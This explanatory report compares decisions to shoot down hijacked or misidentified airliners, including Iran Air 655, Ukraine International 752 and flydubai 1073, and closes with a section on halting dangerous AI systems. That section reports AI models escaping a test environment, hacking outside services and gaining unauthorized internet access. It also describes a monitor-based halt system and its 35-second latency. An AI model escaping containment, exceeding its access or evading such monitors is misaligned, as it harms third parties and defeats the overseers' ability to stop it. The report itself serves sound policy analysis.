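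None of these airliners had hijackers aboard, which limits the comparison. The American and Iranian crews misidentified the aircraft. When hijackers seize a domestic flight, controllers usually know which aircraft it is, and the likely errors are about who is flying it and what they intend. Those two crews were also working in or near a battle and had no fighter nearby to identify the aircraft by sight. A fighter does not always prevent a mistaken shoot-down, however, since a Soviet fighter pilot destroyed Korean Air Lines 007. The cases can show how people in a hurry handle ambiguous signs and unanswered calls, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate because they exclude the times when a crew held its fire.

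### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later the cruiser hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks in the operations room.

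Rogers believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was coming to join the battle. A sailor had briefly picked up a transponder code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced the aircraft as an F-14. The investigators concluded that his device was still pointing at the airfield after the Airbus had left it, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was transmitting a civilian code throughout. When another crew member checked, he received only the civilian code, but he remained convinced the aircraft was an F-14.

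In the last half minute, the same crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was climbing through 12,000 feet, as his own console would have shown. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new information to fit what he already expects. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at the altitude on his own console. One officer had called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

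Rogers did not need permission to defend his ship. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked USS Stark in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, the rules were revised to make clear that captains did not have to wait for the first shot. Rogers still consulted his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, in Bahrain. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, he told Less that he meant to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, but told him to warn it first. Less had no live data link to check the identification, so he relied on the Vincennes's report that the aircraft was an F-14.

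Two crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the cruiser, recalled identifying the aircraft as a regular passenger flight. They said they had reported this to a senior officer on their ship, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the crew members' identification reached Rogers.

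The Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings but did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Rogers took the airliner's silence as evidence of hostility.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Rogers. He argued that an attacker might transmit a civilian code or fly along an airway as camouflage. Without the F-14 report, he said, the aircraft would still have carried its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. In his view, Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and no one did.

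That is a fair account of the captain's position, but it also shows a fault in the procedure. If a civilian transponder code and a flight path within an airway are treated as such weak evidence, an innocent pilot who does not hear the warnings has almost no way to show that his plane is harmless.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent affected Rogers's decision to fire. Crowe doubted that it had been decisive, while General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

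Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist gave the air warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to verify what he told the captain, but Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported the outcome. Crowe and Fogarty also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

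### Ukraine International Airlines 752

At about 2:00 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American forces were using. Iran expected retaliation and had moved mobile air defence units close to Tehran's international airport, but it left the airspace over the city open. At 6:12 a Boeing 737 took off for Kyiv. A crew from the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, shot it down with short-range Tor missiles, killing all 176 people aboard.

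The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), prepared by a forensic team with access to classified intelligence, sets out the timing. Much of that information comes from Iran's final report.

| Time | Event | Seconds since the operator classed it as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 6:13:56 | The operator classes the aircraft as a threat | 0 |
| 6:14:19 | He tries to report it to his coordination centre, by Iran's account | 23 |
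| 6:14:39 | With no reply, he fires | 43 |
| 6:15:09 | He fires a second missile | 73 |

The operator probably took the airliner for a cruise missile. Iran said that his unit's direction indicator was off by 105 degrees, so an aircraft leaving the airport to the southeast would have seemed to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The Government of Canada found this plausible but not enough to explain the mistake, because the fault would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or hidden its climb. Nine other flights had left the airport that day. If the operator had asked his commanders about any of those he could see, they should have noticed that his directions were wrong.

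Iran's rules required the operator to get approval from the coordination centre before firing. Iran said his message never got through, and a Revolutionary Guards general blamed either jamming or an overloaded network. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, but it could not confirm that he had tried to call. It also found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without permission, which suited Iran's leaders because it put most of the blame on him.

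In April 2023 a military court in Tehran convicted ten members of the armed forces. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the commander of the missile system received 13 years in prison, ten of them enforceable, and the others received one to three years, after a trial "lacking any transparency". DW reported the judiciary's finding that the commander had fired "contrary to orders". *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison* quotes the judiciary as blaming his "misplaced belief that the discovered target was hostile".

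If Iran's account is true, delegation did not cause the disaster, because the operator had no authority to decide to fire and broke a rule against firing without a reply. The Canadian team thought Iran had probably moved authority further down the chain of command than usual that night, but considered it very unlikely that the operator had received it.

But delegation is meant for situations like this one, when someone sees an apparent attack and cannot reach a superior. If Iran had given its operator the emergency power that General McKinley held, he would have fired the same missile with permission. The case is therefore a strong argument against delegating to a person who can see only one screen, but a weaker one against delegating to a regional commander with several radars and a line to air traffic control.

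The case for blaming unreliable communications is more direct, though a working line would have saved the airliner only if the person who answered knew more than the operator. Someone should have, because by Iran's account a joint civil and military centre had handled the flight's clearance about 20 minutes before the launch. The Canadian team could not establish whether the flight's details reached the missile unit's commanders, but it concluded that the commanders had very likely missed many earlier chances to correct the operator. The call from the Vincennes shows that reaching a superior is not enough if he has to rely on the caller's mistaken report.

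### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences hit an Embraer 190 that was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia. The aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

According to Yuz.uz, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that a Russian air defence system had downed the aircraft. He said Russian forces had been tracking Ukrainian drones that day and also mentioned technical failures in the system.

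On 15 April 2026 the two governments announced a settlement. The English text of the *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the cause as the "unintended operation of an air defense system", while the Russian state agency TASS translated the phrase as an "unintentional strike". The ministry's wording could describe equipment that fired when nobody meant it to, but TASS's could also cover a crew that decided to shoot at a drone and hit an airliner by mistake.

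The announcement does not explain what the crew believed, how long they had, who held authority to fire or whether anyone asked a superior. Meduza's *Russia and Azerbaijan say they have settled all issues* (2026) pointed out that it also omits the terms of the compensation. Azerbaijan had also demanded punishment for those responsible, but JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* reported that it had dropped this demand. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has since called every question about the crash fully settled, according to Radio Azattyq's *Лавров*. Because no prosecution is expected, the missing details may stay secret.

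Until they emerge, the case is poor evidence about delegation. It does show that a missile may not bring an airliner down at once, which is a practical problem for anyone planning to stop a hijacked one. Flight 8243 crossed a sea after it was hit, and flight 752 flew for more than three minutes after the first explosion. Fighters carry different missiles, but an order that arrives when an airliner is a minute from its target may be too late even if the pilot obeys immediately.

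### Why most alarms would be false

Suicide hijackings are so rare that even a careful officer would usually be wrong when he identified one. In a hypothetical example, air defence officers deal over many years with 10,000 airliners that have gone silent and left their routes. Hijackers mean to crash ten of them, and the officers recognise nine of the ten. If the officers also mistake more than nine of the other 9,990 flights for attacks, most of their identifications will be wrong. The example probably exaggerates how common attacks are.

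| Share of harmless flights judged hostile | Harmless flights judged hostile | Attacks recognised | Chance that a flight judged hostile is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 1% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 9 | 90% |

The last column shows the share of flights judged hostile that really were attacks. In the second row, that is 9 out of 109, or about 8 per cent. These officers correctly judge 99 per cent of harmless flights, yet about 11 in 12 of the flights they call hostile are harmless. Recognising the tenth attack as well would raise the share only to 9 per cent, while clearing more of the harmless flights would raise it far more.

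The result also depends on how common attacks are. If one suspicious flight in ten were an attack, the second row's figure would rise from 8 to 91 per cent. After two airliners have hit buildings, an officer has good reason to think that a third silent aircraft is hostile. But people also make more mistakes about harmless flights on such a morning, as the false reports of 11 September showed, which lowers the figure.

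According to the Vincennes investigation, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges in the month before the shoot-down, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. The last confirmed Iranian air force attack on a ship had come in February. So even if the aircraft had been an F-14, as Rogers believed, it probably would not have been attacking, though a gun battle nearby made an attack more likely than usual. A hijacked airliner raises the same difficulty, because confirming that hijackers are aboard does not show that they intend to crash it.

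Even if most alarms are false, holding fire is not necessarily the best choice. Suppose an airliner carries 150 people and would kill 1,500 on the ground, a missile would stop it, and the passengers would die anyway in a real attack. On a simple count of lives, firing saves more people on average than it kills once the chance of an attack exceeds 9 per cent. If only 150 people on the ground are at risk, the threshold is 50 per cent. The German Court rejected this kind of counting. Even those who accept it need a realistic estimate of the chance of an attack, and the table shows how easily an officer could overestimate it.

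### What extra minutes can add

A second check can make a judgement that a flight is hostile much more reliable if it is independent of the first. If the officers who misjudge 1 per cent of harmless flights had another test that was just as good but made different mistakes, it would confirm about eight of the nine attacks they had recognised and clear 99 of the 100 false alarms. The chance that a flight judged hostile really was an attack would rise from 8 to 89 per cent. A second test that only repeated the first would probably make everyone feel more certain, but the chance would stay at 8 per cent.

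Something like that repetition happened on the Vincennes. Rogers had meant to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away, a delay of roughly a minute and a half. Fogarty praised his restraint, but during the delay Rogers mostly heard increasingly alarming reports from the same team. Three others agreed that the aircraft was descending, and Crowe was not sure that they had reached that conclusion independently. Checking the altitude reading would have taken a few seconds and been more useful than the whole delay.

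The Iranian operator also waited, for 20 seconds, but learned nothing new. Missile experts told the Canadian team that even after launching, he could probably have stopped a missile from hitting by cutting off its radar guidance, but he received no information that would have led him to do so.

When an airliner is hijacked, the missing information is about the people at the controls. It can be worth waiting for a fighter pilot to look into the cockpit or for a call from the cabin, as long as fighters can still stop the aircraft well short of its target. Waiting for a minister to look at the same radar track is worth much less, unless he knows something the commander does not. Delegating the decision to a commander could therefore reduce mistakes, but only if he uses the time saved to gather more information rather than to fire earlier.

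## Other countries' rules and the flydubai flight of September 2026

Most governments that have spoken publicly about shoot-down authority give it to a senior politician. They differ on who has the authority if that politician cannot be reached, and several keep this secret.

### Laws, policies and secret rules

Poland added a shoot-down rule to its Aviation Act in 2004. Article 122a allowed the state to destroy a civil aircraft if state security required it and the air defence command found that someone was using the aircraft unlawfully, in particular for a terrorist attack. The defence minister was responsible for the decision. The head of the Supreme Court challenged the article, and the Constitutional Tribunal struck it down on 30 September 2008, in case K 44/07.

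The Polish judges drew on the German ruling of 2006. They held that the article treated passengers as objects and violated their dignity and their right to legal protection of life. They also found the wording too vague, since "state security" could cover a threat to a military site as easily as one to a crowd. Poland is not a federation, so the Tribunal had no equivalent of the German Court's argument about the powers of the states, and its ruling shows that the dignity argument can defeat a shoot-down law without it.

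Russia's law On Countering Terrorism, passed in March 2006, takes the opposite course. Under Article 7, the armed forces destroy an aircraft in either of two situations if there is a real danger of deaths or an environmental catastrophe. In the first, the aircraft ignores radio commands and the signals of intercepting fighters, and then refuses to land. In the second, the authorities have reliable information that someone has seized the aircraft or may use it for a terrorist act, and they have tried everything the circumstances allow to make it land. The article does not mention passengers or name the official who decides, and it leaves the procedure to government regulations. The first situation does not require any sign of a hijacking, so an airliner with an unconscious crew could meet most of the conditions.

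In August 2005 India adopted a policy that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if it appeared to be heading for a strategic target. The country's earlier experience had been with traditional hijackings, such as that of December 1999, when hijackers took an Indian Airlines flight to Kandahar and traded the passengers for prisoners. According to Indian press reports at the time, the Cabinet Committee on Security would normally decide whether to shoot. If it could not meet, the prime minister, the defence minister or the home minister could give the order, or, as a last resort, a senior air force officer. Of the rules described here, India's comes closest to the American delegation, but it goes further by publicly naming several substitutes.

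British governments have said little except that ministers would decide. The best public evidence of how this works is a story in Tony Blair's memoir, *A Journey* (2010). An airliner that had been out of contact for some time was heading towards London, and a fighter was in the air. Blair spent several minutes on the line with a senior Royal Air Force commander, trying to judge whether this was an attack or a mishap. When the deadline came he decided to wait, and moments later the airliner, which had had a technical fault, restored contact.

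Blair is the only source for this account, and he gives no date. If it is accurate, he had no better information than the commander, and both relied on instinct. His decision to wait was right, but it would have been disastrous if the aircraft had been attacking.

In France, the prime minister is responsible for air defence in peacetime and would give the order to shoot down an airliner. A senior air force officer is always on call to brief him. The government has not published the conditions for firing or the arrangements for when the prime minister cannot be reached.

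| Country | Who decides | If that person is unavailable | Conditions | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2004–2008 | Defence minister | Not stated in Article 122a | State security requires it; aircraft in unlawful use | Not mentioned; the Tribunal held that the state may not sacrifice them |
| Russia | Not named in the law | Not stated in the law | Aircraft refuses to land, or reliable information of a seizure or planned attack; real danger of deaths or environmental catastrophe | Not mentioned |
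| India | Cabinet Committee on Security | One of three ministers, then a senior air force officer, by press reports | Aircraft appears to be a missile heading for a strategic target | Their presence does not rule out firing |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister or another minister | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| France | Prime minister | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Israel | Prime minister, by press reports | Secret | Extreme cases only; full text secret | Their presence does not rule out firing |

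### What the fighter pilots saw at Helios 522

Several of these rules assume that fighter pilots can find out what is happening on board. Two Greek fighter pilots had an unusually good chance to do so on 14 August 2005. Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737 with 121 people aboard, left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens at 9:07. The crew had not noticed that the cabin pressure system was set to manual, and they misunderstood the horn that warned them of thinning air. They last spoke to the ground at about 9:20 and then lost consciousness. The autopilot flew the aircraft to the Athens area and put it into a holding pattern.

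According to a timeline Greek accident investigators published in 2006, two F-16s took off at 11:05, an hour and three-quarters after the last radio contact, and reached the airliner at about 11:24. At 11:32 one of the pilots reported that the captain's seat was empty and that someone was slumped over the controls in the other seat. In the cabin he saw oxygen masks hanging down and three passengers sitting motionless with masks on. There was no sign of fire or damage.

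This was strong evidence against a hijacking, and radar could not have supplied it. But the pilot's report came about eight minutes after the interception, even though it was daylight and the aircraft was flying steadily round the same track.

At 11:49 the pilot saw a man without an oxygen mask enter the cockpit and sit down in the captain's seat. The pilot tried to attract the man's attention but failed. A minute later the left engine stopped, and the airliner left the holding pattern and began to descend.

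The man was a flight attendant, Andreas Prodromou, who had some pilot training and was probably trying to save the aircraft. It was descending because it was running out of fuel. From the F-16, his actions and the descent could have looked like a hijacker taking control and starting an attack. The cockpit recorder captured him calling for help, but nobody on the ground heard him. The second engine stopped at noon, and the airliner crashed into hills north-east of Athens three minutes later, killing everyone aboard.

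The fighter pilots could see who was in the cockpit and whether they were moving, but not why the first officer had collapsed or what the newcomer meant to do. Their earlier report gave the authorities good reason to doubt that he was an attacker, but pilots arriving at 11:49 would have seen only an unconscious pilot, a stranger at the controls and an aircraft going down near a capital city.

### Flydubai flight 1073

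On 30 September 2026 a flydubai Boeing 737 left Dubai for Tel Aviv with about 170 people aboard, most of them Israelis. Over Saudi Arabia the co-pilot attacked the captain, Smit Machchhar. *Minute by minute* (Ben Kimon and Eichner, 2026), a reconstruction published by the Israeli news site Ynet the same day, gives the planned flight time as about three hours and 15 minutes, which would have brought the aircraft to Tel Aviv at about 9:20 Israeli time.

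| Israeli time | Event | Minutes before planned arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 6:05 | Take-off from Dubai | 195 |
| 8:21 | First steep dive | 59 |
| 8:31 | Transponder briefly sends 7700, the code for a general emergency | 49 |
| 8:38 | Transponder sends 7500, the hijacking code; Israel scrambles two fighters | 42 |
| 9:20 | Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defence Minister Israel Katz hold an urgent consultation | 0 |
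| About 10:00 | Landing at Tabuk, Saudi Arabia | – |

Reuters' *Explainer-What do we know about flydubai flight 1073?* (2026) reported that in its worst dive the aircraft fell more than 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds. According to the Associated Press' *Inside FlyDubai's 4-hour ordeal* (2026), the aircraft lost height, zigzagged for 200 seconds, climbed, and then dropped again.

Machchhar, lying wounded on the cockpit floor, managed to open the door during one of the dives, and passengers and flydubai staff came in and overpowered the co-pilot. One passenger said he then steadied the aircraft, which he knew how to do from a television programme about air crashes. Two off-duty flydubai pilots on board took over and landed it at Tabuk.

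Officials on the ground knew very little of this. The Israeli air force radioed the cockpit after the dive and got no reply. An Israeli official told Reuters that the transponder was off for nearly half an hour at one point. Israel closed its airspace and launched fighters, and Saudi Arabia later launched fighters too.

The hijacking code was the clearest warning Israel received, but the attack was probably over when it was sent. Reuters places the distress signals after the aircraft had stabilised, and passengers had entered the cockpit earlier, during the dives. It is unclear from the published accounts who set the code. If one of the rescuers set it, he used it correctly, since it stands for unlawful interference. But a controller who received it could not have told whether hijackers still held the aircraft or the people aboard had just retaken it.

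### The "World Trade" directive

Israel's air force responded under a standing order. On the day of the attack, Ben Kimon (2026) wrote in *From secret orders to fighter jets* that the order's name was barred from publication, although the Ynet timeline had already printed it as "Global Trade". Ten days later, Ben Kimon (2026) called it "World Trade" in *The IDF order activated during the flydubai hijack attempt*. These are probably two translations of one Hebrew name.

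Under the order, the air force can launch fighters if an aircraft leaves its route, ignores radio calls, sends a distress signal, or even has a technical fault or needs to land urgently for a sick passenger. The air force stressed that using the order does not mean there is a security threat. Once airborne, the fighters can identify the aircraft and escort it to an airport, while officials consider closing Israel's airspace.

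A shoot-down requires much more. Ben Kimon describes it as an exceptionally rare decision that would follow consultations with senior defence officials acting under the political leadership. It would be meant to prevent a greater disaster, such as mass deaths on the ground or an attack on a strategic site that would badly damage national security. Protecting a strategic site for national security is a broader aim than saving lives, and resembles the appeal to state security that the Polish Tribunal rejected.

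The most detailed account of the steps in between comes from CBS News. Gutman (2026), in *Israel was prepared to shoot down FlyDubai plane after attack on captain*, reported on 5 October that Israel had been ready to destroy the aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel was prepared to shoot down flydubai flight amid attempted hijacking* summarised what his two Israeli sources said about the procedure:

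1. A committee whose members are chosen in advance meets, and the military sets up a command centre.
2. If the airliner keeps coming and reaches a set distance from Israel, fighters enter Jordanian airspace to meet it.
3. The fighter pilots fly as close as they can, look into the cockpit, try to make contact, and check the cabin windows for panic or other signs of a seizure.
4. They report to the air force and the committee.
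5. If the committee concludes that hijackers have the aircraft, and they stay silent and make no demands, the defence minister and the prime minister join the decision.

The sources did not disclose the distance. Fixing it in advance means nobody has to argue about when to act while the airliner is approaching, and it gives the pilots time to look before anyone has to decide. An airliner flying at 500 miles an hour covers 200 miles in 24 minutes, so even if the fighters met it 200 miles out, all the remaining steps would have to take less than 24 minutes.

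Israel would also want to fire well before the end of that time, even though the evidence is weakest early on, because wreckage would probably kill fewer people in the Jordanian desert than in greater Tel Aviv.

The visual check might not have helped much with flight 1073. Fighter pilots who reached it after the struggle would have seen an unfamiliar person at the controls, perhaps blood, and frightened passengers near the cockpit. A successful hijacking could have looked much the same. They would have learned more by talking to one of the off-duty pilots over the radio, but would have had to decide whether to believe him.

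Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan airliner in 1973, killing more than 100 people, according to Fox News. The airliner had strayed over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel then occupied. The fighter pilots flew close enough to signal to the crew and believed that the crew had understood and refused to land. But the crew seem to have thought that they were over Egypt and that the fighters were Egyptian. David Elazar, the head of the armed forces, authorised the attack. If the CBS account is right, the prime minister now makes that decision.

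In April 2007, Israeli leaders came close to having to decide whether to shoot down an airliner. A Continental Airlines Boeing 777 from Newark was approaching without answering demands to identify itself. Agence France-Presse (2007) reported that four fighters took off, and cited an Israeli television report that the air force had warned Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, his defence minister and the chief of staff that it was about to fire. According to Israel National News, the fighters forced the airliner to change course, its pilot then restored contact, and all 273 passengers landed safely. An air force officer told Israel Radio that the pilots had treated the flight as an attack in progress.

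The 2007 interception worked because a conscious and innocent pilot could respond to it. Other alarms have had even less basis. Jewish News' *Israel Air Force escorts London flight into Ben Gurion after onboard scare* describes fighters escorting an airliner because someone aboard had renamed a Wi-Fi hotspot to the Arabic word for "terrorist".

### Where the accounts differ

The reports disagree about the prime minister's role. The Jerusalem Post reports that the defence minister and the prime minister would make the final decision together. Open Magazine's *Israel Was Ready To Shoot Down Flydubai Jet*, also summarising CBS, reports that the prime minister alone would make it. Both accounts rely on the same two anonymous sources, and Ben Kimon's description of the directive refers only to the "political leadership". It is fairly safe to conclude that elected politicians would decide, but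 less clear which of them could act without the other.

It is also unclear where the aircraft turned away. The Jerusalem Post says that Israel recalled its fighters after establishing that the airliner had turned towards Saudi Arabia while about 400 miles from Israel. Reuters says it changed course over Jordan, but nowhere in Jordan is much more than 200 miles from Israel. The 400-mile figure would fit the aircraft's likely position at the time of the first dive, nearly an hour before it was due to land, so the two reports may be describing different moments. How close Israel came to a decision depends on where the aircraft turned. At 400 miles there was still time to wait, but an airliner that reached Jordan could already have crossed the line at which Israeli fighters were to meet it.

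Other discrepancies matter less to the question of authority. Ynet and the Jerusalem Post give the drop as 14,000 feet, while Reuters gives 16,000. Early witnesses described a knife, but prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where flydubai is based, later identified the weapon as the cockpit's emergency axe. A medical report on the captain's head injuries supports this, according to Pavithran's *flydubai incident probe*.

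On the first day, officials said that the incident was not a hijacking, according to Open Magazine's *Flydubai Dubai-Tel Aviv flight scare*. The term does not quite fit, because a co-pilot is authorised to be at the controls. But under the reported Israeli procedure, ministers receive the case only after officials conclude that someone has hijacked the aircraft. If officials had spent time debating the definition, the airliner would have kept flying towards Israel.

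The UAE's attorney-general, Hamad Saif al Shamsi, gave the fullest official account of the motive on 9 October. According to The Straits Times' *Omani flydubai co-pilot planned 911-style suicide attack on Israel flight, says UAE* (2026), he said the co-pilot, a 29-year-old Omani, had meant to crash into a terminal at Ben Gurion Airport and had modelled his plan on the September 11 attacks. The co-pilot had used two earlier flights to Tel Aviv to learn the route. Pavithran adds that the co-pilot reportedly confessed with his lawyer present and said he had acted alone, but that prosecutors were still looking for accomplices.

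The attorney-general also said that flydubai's checks had found no sign of extremism. But officials familiar with the case told reporters that the co-pilot had earlier lost his flying duties in Oman because of concerns about extremist material or views. If the officials are right, someone had useful evidence about him long before radar operators did, but it did not reach the people who cleared him to fly to Israel.

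Lampert, Hepher and colleagues (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia launches air safety probe into flydubai incident, sources say* that Saudi Arabia had opened a separate investigation into what the attack means for aviation safety. International rules do not require such an investigation after a deliberate act. The flight recorders could show who set the transponder codes, when the transponder was off and where the aircraft turned. The criminal case may not need to establish these details.

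### If the aircraft had flown on

If the co-pilot had kept control after the dives and continued towards Tel Aviv without answering the radio, Israel would have had about 40 minutes between the hijacking code and the planned arrival. Under the reported procedure, fighters would have met the airliner over Jordan and the prime minister could have ordered its destruction. The sources told CBS they were confident that Israel could have intercepted it before it reached Tel Aviv. It is plausible that the fighters, which were already in the air, would have arrived in time, but less plausible that the decision would have. Netanyahu and Katz did not begin their consultation until 9:20, when the flight had been due to land. The immediate danger to Israel had probably passed by then, so the episode did not test the decision to shoot, and the timing does not prove that they would have been late in a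 real emergency.

A shoot-down would also have raised difficulties under international law. The aircraft was foreign, and over Jordan it would have been in another country's airspace, so the ban on weapons in Article 3 bis would have applied on almost any reading. Israel would have had to rely on self-defence and also justify using force inside Jordan. It is not clear from the press accounts whether Jordan had agreed to let the fighters in.

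American rules would probably have led to a similar decision through a similar process. With 40 minutes available, NORAD would have had time to reach the president or the defence secretary. A regional commander's power to act alone would have mattered only if NORAD could not reach either of them, or if the politicians were still discussing what to do when the airliner began its final descent. The White House's version of the test, an aircraft heading nose down and threatening people, would have been hard to apply because Flight 1073 did point its nose at the ground, but it was nearly an hour from its target and two men were fighting in the cockpit.

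In Germany, the law would have been a bigger obstacle than time. The cabinet might have been able to agree by telephone on warning shots within forty minutes, but no one could lawfully have given an order to shoot down an airliner with about 170 innocent people aboard. If the co-pilot had ignored the warnings, the government could only have cleared the airport and as much of the city as possible.

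The passengers on flight 1073 overpowered the attacker, which supports the German judges' doubt that anyone can be sure the passengers are doomed. If fighters had been alongside during the dives, with permission to fire if there was clear evidence of an attack, they might have killed everyone on board just as the passengers were saving themselves, but a government cannot count on passengers to succeed.

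The co-pilot's original plan would have left all three countries with almost nothing to decide. According to Israeli media reports of his interrogation, cited in The Straits Times' *Flydubai co-pilot’s chilling 9/11-style plan* (2026), he meant to kill the captain, fly on normally, get clearance to land and then steer into a building or another aircraft at the airport. Without a dive, a missed radio call or a hijacking code, Israel would have had no reason to launch fighters. Once the airliner turned away from the runway, a general or even a fighter pilot with full authority to shoot would have had only seconds to act. The captain, who survived the first blows and opened the cockpit door, had a better chance of stopping the attack than anyone outside the aircraft.

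## What the case shows about fast defensive action against AI systems

Companies and governments now have to decide who may stop a dangerous AI system, how sure that person must be and how quickly the stop must take effect. In 2026 they halted several systems, all of which they could restart. Researchers have also considered irreversible measures, including missile strikes on data centres.

A comparison between AI systems and hijacked airliners depends on the time available, how confidently anyone can identify the danger, whether the act is reversible, the harm to bystanders, and who holds authority. The published proposals for drastic action draw on other precedents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons and their deterrence. The parallels here with shoot-down authority are inferences from the history of airliners, not proposals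 by those researchers.

### Pausing a system and starting it again

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on hold for longer.

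OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, such training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes that system, which covers the computing jobs that run models across the company's research. A second AI model monitors the one in training. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitor can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. It sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job tries to use the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The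 delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because that software keeps a temporary copy of each permission.

By comparison, the vice president's order took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the Northeast sector in 2001. But both figures leave out the time needed to notice a danger and decide how to respond. A fast switch makes little difference if a monitor misses the problem or staff argue over an alert for an hour. It also can't undo what a model has already done to someone else's computers, or stop a copy running on machines that don't require OpenAI's authorization.

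Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. An air defence crew with the same default would treat a broken telephone line as an order to fire, which would be disastrous. OpenAI can accept this default because an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and computing.

Work at OpenAI halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the November page. The company has a slower procedure for larger decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result.

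OpenAI also promises in the framework that if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some safety experts thought the models in the Hugging Face incident might already have reached that level. The commitment is voluntary, although EU law requires leading AI companies to have a policy of this kind. Even if the rule were binding, someone would still have to judge whether a model had reached the level, much as American generals had to judge whether an airliner showed hostile intent.

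### The models withdrawn in June 2026

The US government stopped two models made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI systems. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter on 12 June requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day.

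The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government took a milder measure with OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

Lutnick's department acted without a review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. Outsiders therefore could not tell how strong the evidence was, or whether the danger was too urgent for an interagency review.

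If the order was a mistake, Anthropic and its customers needlessly lost nearly three weeks of use. That loss was real and affected many people who had done nothing wrong, but the government could end it by reversing the order.

### Why a halt needs less evidence than a shoot-down

Suppose a needless halt wastes $10,000 of computing, while a halt that catches a real escape prevents $10 million of damage. On average, halting is worthwhile if the chance of a real escape is above about 0.1 per cent. In the earlier airliner example with 1,500 people at risk on the ground, the threshold was 9 per cent.

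With a threshold that low, a company can tolerate a monitor whose alarms are usually false. When a danger is rare, most alarms are false, as the calculation for silent airliners showed, but a hundred false alarms at $10,000 each would cost only $1 million.

A reversible stop also gives investigators time to find out whether the alarm was justified. They can read the records of what the model did and restart the job if they find nothing wrong. An investigation after a shoot-down can establish whether the people killed were innocent, but it can't reverse the decision.

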